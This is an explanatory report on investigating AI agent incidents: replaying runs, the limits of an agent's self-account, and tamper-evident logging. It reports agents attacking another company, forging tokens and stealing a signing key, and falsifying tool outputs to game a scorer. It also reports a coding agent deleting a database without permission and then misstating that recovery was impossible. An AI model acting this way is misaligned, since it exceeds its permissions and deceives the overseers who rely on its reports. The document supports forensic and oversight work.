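The two sides' records do match on when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found agents noticing around then that their credentials had stopped working. One agent received an error meaning that a service was unavailable, mistakenly decided that too much traffic had probably overwhelmed the service, and planned to wait until it recovered.

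### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the dates they would cover and supplied nearly all their evidence. They could not search its systems directly and had to ask for data. OpenAI had the right to redact their report and gave feedback on several drafts.

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work whatever OpenAI thought of the findings. Their report also opens with a statement of whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe, so outsiders can learn of a serious disagreement even if they cannot learn what it was about.

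OpenAI's conduct during the investigation is also evidence in its favour. After the first transcripts were found to cover only a minority of the attack, OpenAI ran a larger test, confirmed the finding and provided about four times as many transcripts. The investigators had told OpenAI that they would describe any gaps in the data, which may have given it a reason to fill them. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and describe them as forthcoming.

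The investigators could not check OpenAI's evidence against a source outside its control. They tested the transcripts by looking for the agents that wrote the board messages, but both the transcripts and the messages came from OpenAI. If a company removed an agent's transcript and all its messages, that test would not reveal the gap. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. An investigator who also had Hugging Face's raw logs could look for requests that matched no transcript, although many requests would be hard to match because the agents used relays.

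The scope limited the investigators more than the redactions did. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had compromised its systems, or how well it had investigated the incident. They could not examine why staff let the run continue after the 27 June alert, even though that date fell within the period under investigation. The public has only OpenAI's account of that decision, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such signals.

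The day before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI, it published a broader proposal for what an independent investigation into an agent's behaviour should cover. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resemble ones in that proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. Wijk and colleagues list three topics from the proposal that they did not cover: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

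OpenAI's report addresses part of the question about training, using records that the outside investigators did not have. Even a complete set of July transcripts would not settle the question about other circumstances, because it would show only what the agents did in July.

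## Re-running the agent or asking it what happened

An investigator might try to fill a gap in the record by running the agent again or asking it what it did. Both methods produce text written after the incident, which may help explain what happened but cannot replace a record made at the time.

### Playing back a recorded run

Engineers use "replay" for two procedures. In playback, software steps through the old run and returns the recorded output whenever the agent would have called the model or a tool. In a re-run, the model receives the old inputs and produces new outputs.

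*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that does playback. It saves the input and output of each call, along with details such as the model version. Chawla and Koul played back six recorded failures 20 times and got identical results each time without calling a model. Their test agents used simulated models with fixed responses, so the test shows that playback works, but not that a real model would repeat itself.

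Playback is useful for finding faults in the harness, because the harness code runs again on the recorded data. It cannot recover anything missing from the log. It may also go wrong if a step depended on something nobody recorded, such as the time or the contents of a database.

Chronicle can also run some steps live while it plays back the rest. In one of the six failures, a request to trade about $1,000 of stock became an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chawla and Koul played back the model's order and sent it to a new version of the trading tool with a spending cap. The tool blocked it, so the cap would have stopped the original order. The test doesn't show why a model would confuse dollars with shares, or how often.

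It can be hard to tell whether a reconstruction has worked. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two methods of reconstructing failed agent runs. The methods differed widely in how many reconstructions passed a strict text comparison, but the difference mostly disappeared when reconstructions were judged by the database and the task checker. Two runs can print different text and leave the database in the same state. However, a matching database may not include everything a later command needs.

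### Why the same input can give a different answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software uses the scores to choose one. On most servers, the same input does not always produce the same text, even when the temperature is set to zero so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

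The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on its graphics processors, split long sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at that moment.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that differences between runs of the same prompt mostly don't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers often blame. The company's researchers repeated one multiplication of large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result each time. The result changed when they changed the batch size, the number of inputs processed together.

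They then asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

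Causes other than batch size can change a model's answers. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report in *BlockLock* that a model gave different answers on one type of processor even when it handled a single request at a time. They traced this to a standard software component. In one run, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put a competing token ahead, and the model continued with a different text from there.

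A changed token can change an agent's action. When Qi and colleagues varied the batch for 188 requests that called for a tool, the model wrote a different call for two of them, or about 1 percent. An agent may make hundreds of calls. If each call independently had a 1 percent chance of changing, a run of 200 calls would have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one change.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents, 60,000 in total. Runs of the same agent on the same task usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and then led to different solutions. Setting the temperature to zero didn't prevent this. One agent solved 34.4 percent of its tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5 percent in every one of five attempts. An investigator who re-ran that agent once on a task could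 easily get the opposite result from the original run.

### Making a model repeat itself

Since 2025, the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have added modes that aim to give the same output regardless of the batch. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes by processing the same text in different ways, such as splitting a long prompt into pieces. With a small Llama model, most of the modes' settings passed every test. With a small Gemma model, all four settings produced at least one mismatch in every kind of test. The tests compared token scores bit by bit, so a mismatch did not necessarily change the chosen token.

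Qin and colleagues built their own system, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that its scheduling and memory management don't affect the results, given certain assumptions about the underlying hardware and software. The proof covers one fixed set-up on a single processor, and the output may change on different hardware or with a different version of the kernel compiler.

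Making models' answers repeatable has slowed them down a lot. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56 percent.

More recent methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than kernels that ignore batch size. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. BlockLock protects only selected requests, so a company could use something like it for its riskiest agents. The developers took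 these measurements themselves on open-weight models, and results may differ for commercial providers.

Repeatable serving helps an investigation only if the company was using it during the incident. If the company turns it on afterwards, every re-run will give the same answer, but that may not be the answer the agent gave. In the Feynman experiment, the repeatable answer could match at most one of the 80 different answers that ordinary serving produced.

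### What a faithful re-run needs

Xin and colleagues write the output of a single model call as:

*y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)*

Here *x* is the prompt, *s* the random seed, *M* the model's code and weights, *D* the serving software and hardware, *T* the settings their system fixes in advance, and *B* the state of the batch. Their system is meant to produce the same *y* for every *B*. On an ordinary server, an exact re-run might also require recreating the batch, which could contain other customers' requests.

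An agent makes many such calls and acts between them, so its investigators need more.

| What to save | Why a re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| Model weights and exact version | The provider may update or retire the model |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and random seed | They determine how the software chooses among likely tokens |
| Serving software, hardware and numerical precision | They affect the order of additions and the rounding |
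| The exact input to each call, including hidden instructions, earlier reasoning and any compacted summary | The harness may never have held the complete prompt |
| Every tool result, in order | Websites, files and databases change |
| The state of the container and of any outside systems | A new action may need something the original run never touched |

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a "replay bundle" for multi-agent systems that covers part of this list. It holds the recorded exchanges with models and tools, the order of events, the task and the runtime configuration. The order matters because agents working in parallel could have acted in several valid sequences.

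Saved tool results are enough only while the new run makes the same tool calls as the original. If the original agent listed the files in a folder and the new one opens a file instead, the log contains no result to return. The investigator then needs a working copy of the environment. If the incident was destructive, that copy also has to be isolated from real systems, and the model may behave differently if it notices the isolation.

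After the July attack, Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident. Encrypting the model suggests that OpenAI kept it, so a re-run may still be possible. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company makes sense for safety, but it leaves investigators with no way to test how the model behaves. A compromise would be to let them query it on a machine without network access.

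The model alone would not be enough to recreate the attack, because each agent was reacting to messages from hundreds of others, and Hugging Face has since revoked the stolen credentials. Investigators could replay old messages to a single agent, but the other agents would not respond to anything new it wrote.

### What repeated runs can show

Re-running an agent many times can show how often it does something under given conditions, but a few runs are rarely enough. If an agent deletes a database in 14 percent of runs, there is still about a 5 percent chance that 20 runs will include no deletions. So 20 runs without a deletion are only weak evidence that the deletion being investigated was very unlikely.

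Because runs diverge early, a re-run from the beginning may never reach the situation that led to the harm. An investigator can instead give the model the exact recorded input from just before the harmful action and collect many continuations. If the agent deletes the database in 30 of 100 continuations but in only 2 of 100 runs from the beginning, the estimated chance of deletion is about 2% for the task as a whole and about 30% once the agent has reached that situation.

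Investigators also have to decide what counts as the same behaviour. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) gave clinical agents each task five times. In one set of runs with a Llama model, 43 tasks led to medical orders, and in 28 of them the orders varied between runs. The medication differed in five of these tasks and the dose in three. Even when the orders varied, the pass-or-fail verdict was sometimes the same, nearly always because all five runs had failed. An investigator who recorded only that the agent "failed again" might not notice that it had ordered the wrong drug in one run and the wrong dose in another.

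Re-runs can also test causes if the investigator changes one condition and keeps the rest the same. Ezell and colleagues distinguish causes within the system, such as its standing instructions, from causes in its surroundings. In their example, a customer-service agent normally looks up a person's past orders, but gives generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup. An investigator could run the agent many times with the lookup working and many times with it blocked, then compare the advice.

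The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern by varying how clearly the instructions ruled out internet access. If *p₁* is the rate of attacks outside the assignment with the vague instructions and *p₀* the rate with the clear ones, the share of attacks that clear instructions would have prevented is:

*(p₁ − p₀) / p₁*

With the institute's rates of 12.0 and 0.4 percent, that share is about 97 percent. The calculation assumes that clear instructions never provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If a real incident closely resembled these tests, investigators could reasonably conclude that it probably would not have happened without the vague instructions, though they could still be wrong about that particular run.

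A single successful re-run after a change is weak evidence that the change worked. The coding agent that solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts. Someone who kept adjusting its instructions and trying again would often see it succeed and credit the last adjustment, when the success came from repeated attempts.

### The agent's own account

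Asking the agent what happened is much easier than re-running it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its replies on X. The agent wrote that it had run the command without permission, and that it had seen empty database queries and "panicked". It also wrote that he could not get the data back, because Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and said the agent had lacked access to the right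 internal documentation.

The agent was right about the deletion, which anyone could check in the database, but wrong about recovery, apparently because it had no reliable information about that feature. If Lemkin had believed what it said about recovery, he might have given up on data he could restore. Its frank confession made the whole account sound more reliable than it was. Nobody can confirm from the conversation whether anything like panic occurred.

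When someone asks an agent what happened, its answer is new output. The harness adds the question to whatever remains of the conversation and sends it to the model, which writes a likely reply. If compaction has removed the original instruction, or the provider has dropped the earlier reasoning, the model has to answer without it and may fill the gap with something plausible. The question's wording is also part of the input, so asking "Why did you panic?" makes an answer about panic more likely.

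Reasoning written during a run can also leave out the real cause of an action, but unlike an explanation written afterwards, it existed before the action and could have influenced it.

Research on whether models can describe their own workings gives mixed results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which did not match the method it had used.

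Models seem to have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. A model predicted its own responses better than a second model did after training on examples of the first model's behaviour. But this worked only on simple tasks, and predicting a short response is very different from explaining a run of several hours.

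Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to an investigator's question. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's internal activity before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model was apparently consulting some trace of its earlier internal state as well as the text, and altering that trace could lead it to give a false account of what it had done.

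An investigator can check how much an agent's account adds to the transcript by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking it why the agent acted as it did. If the second model offers the same explanation, the agent probably inferred its answer from the transcript too. Asking several fresh copies of the agent the same neutrally worded question shows whether its account is consistent. It is safest to save the logs first and question a copy that has no tools, because a live agent might destroy evidence by trying to repair the damage while it answers.

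The agent's account is most useful when it includes a specific detail that can be checked. For instance, the Replit agent mentioned empty queries, which an investigator could look for in the database log. If they are there, the investigator could re-run the agent from that moment many times, half with empty results and half with normal ones, and count the deletions in each half. If the agent deleted the database equally often in both, the empty results probably weren't the cause.

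## Detecting changes made to a log afterwards

Checking an agent's account against a log helps only if nobody has changed the log since it was written. Wijk and colleagues could not be sure of this for the July message board. Cryptographers have worked on detecting such changes for decades, and most of their methods work for AI agent logs without modification.

The methods depend on a commitment, a short value that anyone can calculate from the contents of a log. A log is tamper-evident if a checker who has the log and a commitment to it published at time *t* can detect whether anyone has since altered, removed or reordered an entry from before *t*.

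This definition doesn't cover entries made after *t*. Detecting a change also requires someone to check the log against the commitment, and to get that commitment from somewhere the person altering the log can't reach. If an intruder deletes the whole log, the commitment proves that a log existed but can't restore it.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any input into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 32 bytes. If one letter of the input changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

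In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)*

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The last hash, called the head, depends on every entry in the log, so it can serve as a commitment to all of them.

Suppose an agent was asked to free up disk space, and entry 3 of its eight-entry log records that it deleted a folder of backups. The log's owner later edits the entry to refer to a temporary folder. When an auditor recalculates the chain, *h₁* and *h₂* match the stored values but *h₃* doesn't. If the owner replaces *h₃* with its new value, the check fails at *h₄*, because the stored *h₄* was calculated from the old *h₃*. To make the chain consistent, the owner has to replace all six hashes from *h₃* to *h₈*.

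A computer can do that almost instantly. The auditor will notice only if they already have the original *h₈* from somewhere else, and even then they won't know which entry changed. The owner could also drop entries 7 and 8, which leaves a valid chain of six. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that someone with enough access can rewrite the system's entire log, and that only a copy of the head kept elsewhere would expose this.

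Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a prototype log for agents by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Using only a hash chain, they detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing both changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash. These results overstate the protection a hash chain gives, because the test evidently left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recalculated them would have escaped detection at every position.

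### Keys that change over time

A secret key makes rewriting harder, because nobody can recalculate the hashes without it. But the logging machine needs the key to write new entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect entries written before such a break-in. The machine uses each key once, calculates the next key from it and destroys the old one. *waxseal*, a small open-source library for agent logs, has a version of this design:

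*sealⱼ = HMAC(Aⱼ, hⱼ)*

*Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)*

*Aⱼ* is the key for entry *j*, and HMAC is a kind of hash that only someone with the key can calculate. An intruder who steals key 500 can work out key 501 but not key 499, because nobody can run a hash function in reverse. So the intruder can't forge a seal for any earlier entry. A checker who has kept the first key on another machine can calculate all the others and test every seal.

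After breaking in, an intruder can write whatever they like in the log. They can also delete the most recent entries without invalidating the seals on the rest. To detect such deletions, waxseal compares the length of the log with the position of the current key, which an intruder can't move back. If the intruder also destroys the key file, the checker can detect that something is wrong but needs another source to determine how long the log was.

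Anyone with the first key can forge the whole log, so this method is better suited to a company guarding against intruders than to two companies that distrust each other. Software bugs can also undo the protection. The waxseal documentation cites flaws reported in 2023 in the sealing feature of systemd-journald, a Linux logging program. According to the same documentation, waxseal can't reliably wipe old keys from memory because Python doesn't allow it.

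### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the head of a hash chain, an auditor needs data about every entry that came after it. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only a few hashes. The tree starts with a hash of each entry, such as *L₃ = H(entry₃)*. The log's software joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash, the root, is left:

*N(3–4) = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)*

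*N(1–4) = H(N(1–2) ‖ N(3–4))*

*R = H(N(1–4) ‖ N(5–8))*

If the owner of the eight-entry log changes entry 3, four of the tree's fifteen hashes change, including the root.

| Entries each hash covers | Hashes that stay the same | Hashes that change |
|---|---|---|
| One | *L₁, L₂, L₄, L₅, L₆, L₇, L₈* | *L₃* |
| Two | *N(1–2), N(5–6), N(7–8)* | *N(3–4)* |
| Four | *N(5–8)* | *N(1–4)* |
| All eight | None | *R* |

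Suppose the auditor has the original root and wants to know whether entry 3 is genuine. The owner gives them the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes *L₄*, *N(1–2)* and *N(5–8)*. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn and compares the final value with the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which may contain other people's data.

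An inclusion proof grows slowly because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. The July message-board data had about 1.2 million entries, between 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and 2²¹ (2,097,152), so a proof for any of them would need at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256.

Logs grow, so an auditor also needs to confirm that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose somebody published the root, *H(N(1–4) ‖ N(5–6))*, when the log had six entries. Now that the log has eight, the owner supplies a consistency proof made up of *N(1–4)*, *N(5–6)* and *N(7–8)*. The auditor calculates the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the published values, the first six entries haven't changed. *AQUAREUM* (2020) credits Crosby and Wallach with extending Merkle trees to append-only logs in this way. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies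 the idea to agents' actions, they showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) explains that a log's operator signs a promise to add each certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, rather than adding it immediately. An agent log that publishes roots at intervals has a similar gap, since an entry has no protection until a published root covers it.

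Ordinary Merkle logs are also poorly suited to some searches. For example, an investigator may want every entry about one agent, with proof that the operator left none out. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, describes trees arranged for looking up values, but their proofs that nobody has removed anything grow in proportion to the log. Some systems combine both kinds of tree.

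### Witnesses and outside storage

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log, each with its own Merkle tree and root. It could show a regulator the version in which the agent deleted a temporary folder, and the customer the one in which it deleted the backups. Every proof would verify against the root of its own version. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks and detected none of them with the hash chain and Merkle tree alone, but detected all ten by comparing each fork with a root they had already published on a blockchain.

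The regulator and the customer could also catch the operator by comparing roots, but they may not know about each other, so witnesses can do it for them. A witness is an independent organization that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof between the two. Readers then reject any root without enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures readers need depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are ten witnesses and up to three might help the operator cheat. If readers require six signatures, the operator could collect six for each of two versions of the log with only two witnesses, both dishonest, signing both. If readers require seven, at least four witnesses would have to sign both versions, and at least one of those four would be honest and refuse. In general, *k* signatures from *n* witnesses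 are enough to prevent this when *2k − n* is greater than the number of dishonest witnesses.

A simpler option is a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the current time to prove that the hash existed by then. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, aims to use qualified timestamps, which have a legal presumption of integrity under the EU's eIDAS regulation. But the authority will stamp any hash it receives, so an operator could obtain valid timestamps for two different versions of a log.

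Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain, where everyone can see the same commitments. At assumed prices, they estimated that recording 100,000 events, with one commitment for every hundred, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With one event per second, an event could wait up to 100 seconds before a commitment covered it. They acknowledge that a blockchain is justified only when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. A business and the company that supplies its agents already have a contract, so they could usually name an intermediary in it.

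Write-once storage prevents changes instead of revealing them. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends storing important agent logs with Amazon's S3 Object Lock in Compliance mode, which stops even the account's owner from deleting a file before its retention period ends. This preserves the entries themselves, which a commitment cannot do. But an outside reader has to trust Amazon, and trust that the company stored the real log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage with a hash chain sufficient for a company's internal audits, which seems right.

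### A hypothetical for the July message board

If OpenAI had kept an append-only log of every directory that anyone created, changed or deleted on the message board from the afternoon of 8 July, and had sent the log's root to an outside witness every ten minutes, the witness would have held about 1,600 roots by the end of 19 July, totalling roughly 52 kilobytes. To do this, OpenAI would have needed to know that the board existed.

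With a copy of that log, investigators could have compared the witness's roots with OpenAI's data to see whether anyone had altered the log afterwards. An agent with administrator permissions could still have deleted a message from the board, but the log would have kept the entry for its creation, or the comparison would have revealed that the entry had been removed. Wijk and colleagues could then have tested their judgement that significant alteration was unlikely. The log would also have helped explain why some messages appear in transcripts but not in OpenAI's copy, because a deleted message would have a creation entry and a failed post would not.

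Even with the witness, a message that an agent posted and then erased from both the board and the log within the same ten minutes might have left no trace. After agents forged an administrator's token on 13 July, they might have been able to send the logging program false entries, which the witness would have sealed along with the true ones. The log would not have covered files that agents passed to one another through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. Earlier commitments could have confirmed that a surviving copy of the board OpenAI erased on 6 July was genuine, but they could not have recovered its contents if no copy survived.

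### Draft standards for agent logs

Several people have proposed standard formats for agent logs as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. The IETF has not adopted any of the drafts discussed here as a standard.

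*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash chain in which each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous one, with optional digital signatures. A separate component should write the records for agents whose identity an authority has certified, but agents with weaker identity checks may write their own. In high-risk systems, any action that changes something outside the agent needs a record both before and after it happens. The earlier record is useful because it survives if the action crashes the harness.

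Sharif's draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the records and stores only their hashes. On its own, such a log would contain the tool's name but not the command, like OpenTelemetry's default trace. If a company keeps the contents in a separate system, matching hashes prove that nobody has altered them. The draft also has an optional field for a hash of the model's reasoning. A deployer who never receives the reasoning can't calculate this hash, but the field could be valuable if the model's provider filled it in. The provider could keep the reasoning secret, and an investigator who later obtained the text could check that it was the original.

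Sharif's revision, dated 19 August 2026, still gives August 2026 as the start date for the EU's logging rules for high-risk systems, although the EU had already postponed them.

Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes a single file containing an agent's log, the proof that it is intact and a program to check that proof. The draft has a serious flaw. It calculates each entry's hash from seven fields:

*row_hash = H(row_id : session_id : action_type : tool_name : cost_cents : timestamp : prev_hash)*

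The hash does not cover the fields for inputs, outputs and errors. If an entry records that an agent ran a command to delete a folder of backups, someone could replace it with a command that only lists the folder's contents, and the hash would stay the same. Stone claims that modifying any field is detectable, but notes elsewhere in the draft that the hash leaves out the outputs.

Including the checking program is also risky, because anyone who forges the file could replace the program with one that always reports success. Stone warns that a valid file doesn't prove the recorded actions happened, and that nobody vouches for the public key inside it. The draft says a file proves completeness, but this means only that nobody has removed entries from the chain. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues, signatures and hash chains can't reveal an event that was never logged. AIVS expired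 in September 2026.

Other drafts build on SCITT, an IETF project that applies transparency logs to supply chains. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines it with remote attestation, which provides evidence about the environment a record came from. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a common signed format for agents' conversations, including their tool calls and reasoning. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the company operating the agent signs each record and an independent custodian runs the log. Of these arrangements, this one limits the operator most, because the custodian would hold the original record if the operator tried to revise it.

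### Research systems and what they cost

The recent research papers claim little new cryptography. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the full record of an agent's run with an existing signature format, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log, and presents the combination as its contribution. The papers differ more in what they put into the log entries than in their cryptography.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action, including what the agent proposed to do, what actually ran, what changed as a result and who approved it. They leave out the model's reasoning because of privacy, intellectual property and possible restrictions in providers' contracts. Their structured entries may be more useful in everyday investigations than the cryptography. In a simulated incident, a keyword search of an ordinary log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant,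 while a search of the structured fields found the check directly. However, the keyword search was a weak baseline, and the researchers had designed both the incident and the queries.

The measured costs are small for agents whose tool calls take seconds.

| System | Reported cost or speed | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log | 10,000 simulated events, 30 runs |
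| Agent Audit Trail | About 2 milliseconds per signed record, and 50 to 200 milliseconds for an outside timestamp | "Commodity hardware", with no further details |

For a run of 10,000 tool calls, the Flight Recorder would take about half a second, plus about three seconds to sign one commitment per hundred calls. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tried it on records from a real coding agent, but with only 38 events. By Sharif's figures, signing 10,000 records would take about 20 seconds, and getting a separate timestamp for each would take between 8 and 33 minutes. Sharif recommends timestamping records in batches.

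Speed matters more for operating system logs, because one tool call can start thousands of processes. Zhao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, found that existing tamper-evident systems lost a lot of data under heavy load. They report that their system, Nitro, performed 10 to 25 times better under high stress and 2 to 10 times better in realistic use, while losing almost no data.

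### Who holds the signing key

A signature shows that someone with the key approved a log entry. If the key is stored in the agent's container, the agent or anyone who takes control of it may be able to read the key. A server's keys can also be stolen. In the July attack, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens.

*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) gives the signing key to the platform that manages the agents, and concludes that an agent can't forge, alter or omit its own records. The claims about forging and altering are reasonable if the platform is secure, but the claim about omission also requires every action to pass through the platform. The platform's owner can still sign a second version of the log, so a company that may end up in a dispute over its own agent also needs a witness.

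### Changes of format

A hash is computed from exact bytes, so two copies of the same data can have different hashes. One program may write a number as 1 and another as 1.0, or they may list the same fields in different orders. Sharif and Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with this by prescribing one way to write each entry before hashing it.

Updates to the logging software can cause false alarms about tampering. waxseal's documentation describes a production system whose developers added fields to the hash calculation without marking which entries used the old version. Every earlier entry then failed verification, as if it had been altered. After a false alarm like that, staff may ignore a warning of actual tampering.

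waxseal stores an identifier for the format in every entry. If the checking program doesn't recognize the identifier, it reports the entry as unverifiable instead of broken. This avoids false alarms, but somebody still has to follow up each unverifiable entry, because an attacker might be able to relabel an altered entry to get the milder result.

### Erasing personal data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people require a company to erase their data in some circumstances. Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the company needs a way to remove the entry's contents without losing the proof that the rest of the log is unaltered.

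Sharif solves this by replacing the entry with a "tombstone", which contains the reason for the deletion and the original entry's hash. The next record's hash no longer matches the tombstone, but a checking program accepts the break because of the stored hash. But someone who wants to hide an action could replace its record with a tombstone that gives a privacy request as the reason. The draft describes no way for the checking program to confirm that anyone made such a request. The tombstone also keeps the original signature, which no longer matches the contents.

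aiAuthZ instead stores the contents in encrypted form and calculates the chain from hashes of the contents. The company can later clear the encrypted data without breaking the chain, and the system adds an entry recording that it did so. The log continues to show that a decision took place and what the outcome was.

The Flight Recorder also encrypts each event's contents with a different key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. The system derives each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an event's key doesn't make the event unreadable while the batch key survives, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the deleted key. By their formula, anyone with the master secret can also recalculate a deleted batch key. Destroying the master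 secret would make every event unreadable. Giving each event an independent random key would avoid this problem, but the company would have more keys to store.

A hash can reveal personal data if the original contents are easy to guess. If an entry contains only a ten-digit phone number, a modern graphics card can hash every possible number within seconds and find the one that matches. Adding a secret random value to the contents before hashing them prevents this, as long as the company destroys the value along with the contents.

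AWS advises removing personal data before it reaches the log, but this can destroy evidence, just as removing secrets can. If a company using write-once storage misses some personal data, it can't delete that data until the retention period ends. The company can encrypt the log's contents before storing them, then destroy the key if someone asks for erasure.

However, a company under investigation could destroy keys just as easily, and every hash in the log would still verify. Somebody outside the company should therefore hold a copy of the keys from the time an incident comes to light until investigators have read the entries they need.

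## Entries that are false when written

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still be wrong, because hash chains and Merkle proofs protect whatever the recorder received, including false reports.

Suppose a company asks an agent to export its customer records. At 14:02 the harness logs a command to create `customers.csv`, followed by the output "file created". The next day an engineer finds that the file does not exist, though every hash in the log verifies. The entry may still have been true when the harness wrote it, because a later command or a container reset could have deleted the file. But it was already false if the export program reported success after failing, or if something in the container stopped the command and returned a made-up output.

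One of the July agents deliberately produced almost this situation. It tested a way to falsify tool calls, using a command that should have created a file and printed a particular output. The output was fake, and the file never appeared.

### Falsified tool calls in July

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, containing tool calls in which the recorded command or output differed from the real one. The agents were trying to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer. In the earliest tests they could only add text to a genuine output. By 11 July some could replace the output entirely or run a command other than the recorded one. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and were easy to spot once somebody looked at them.

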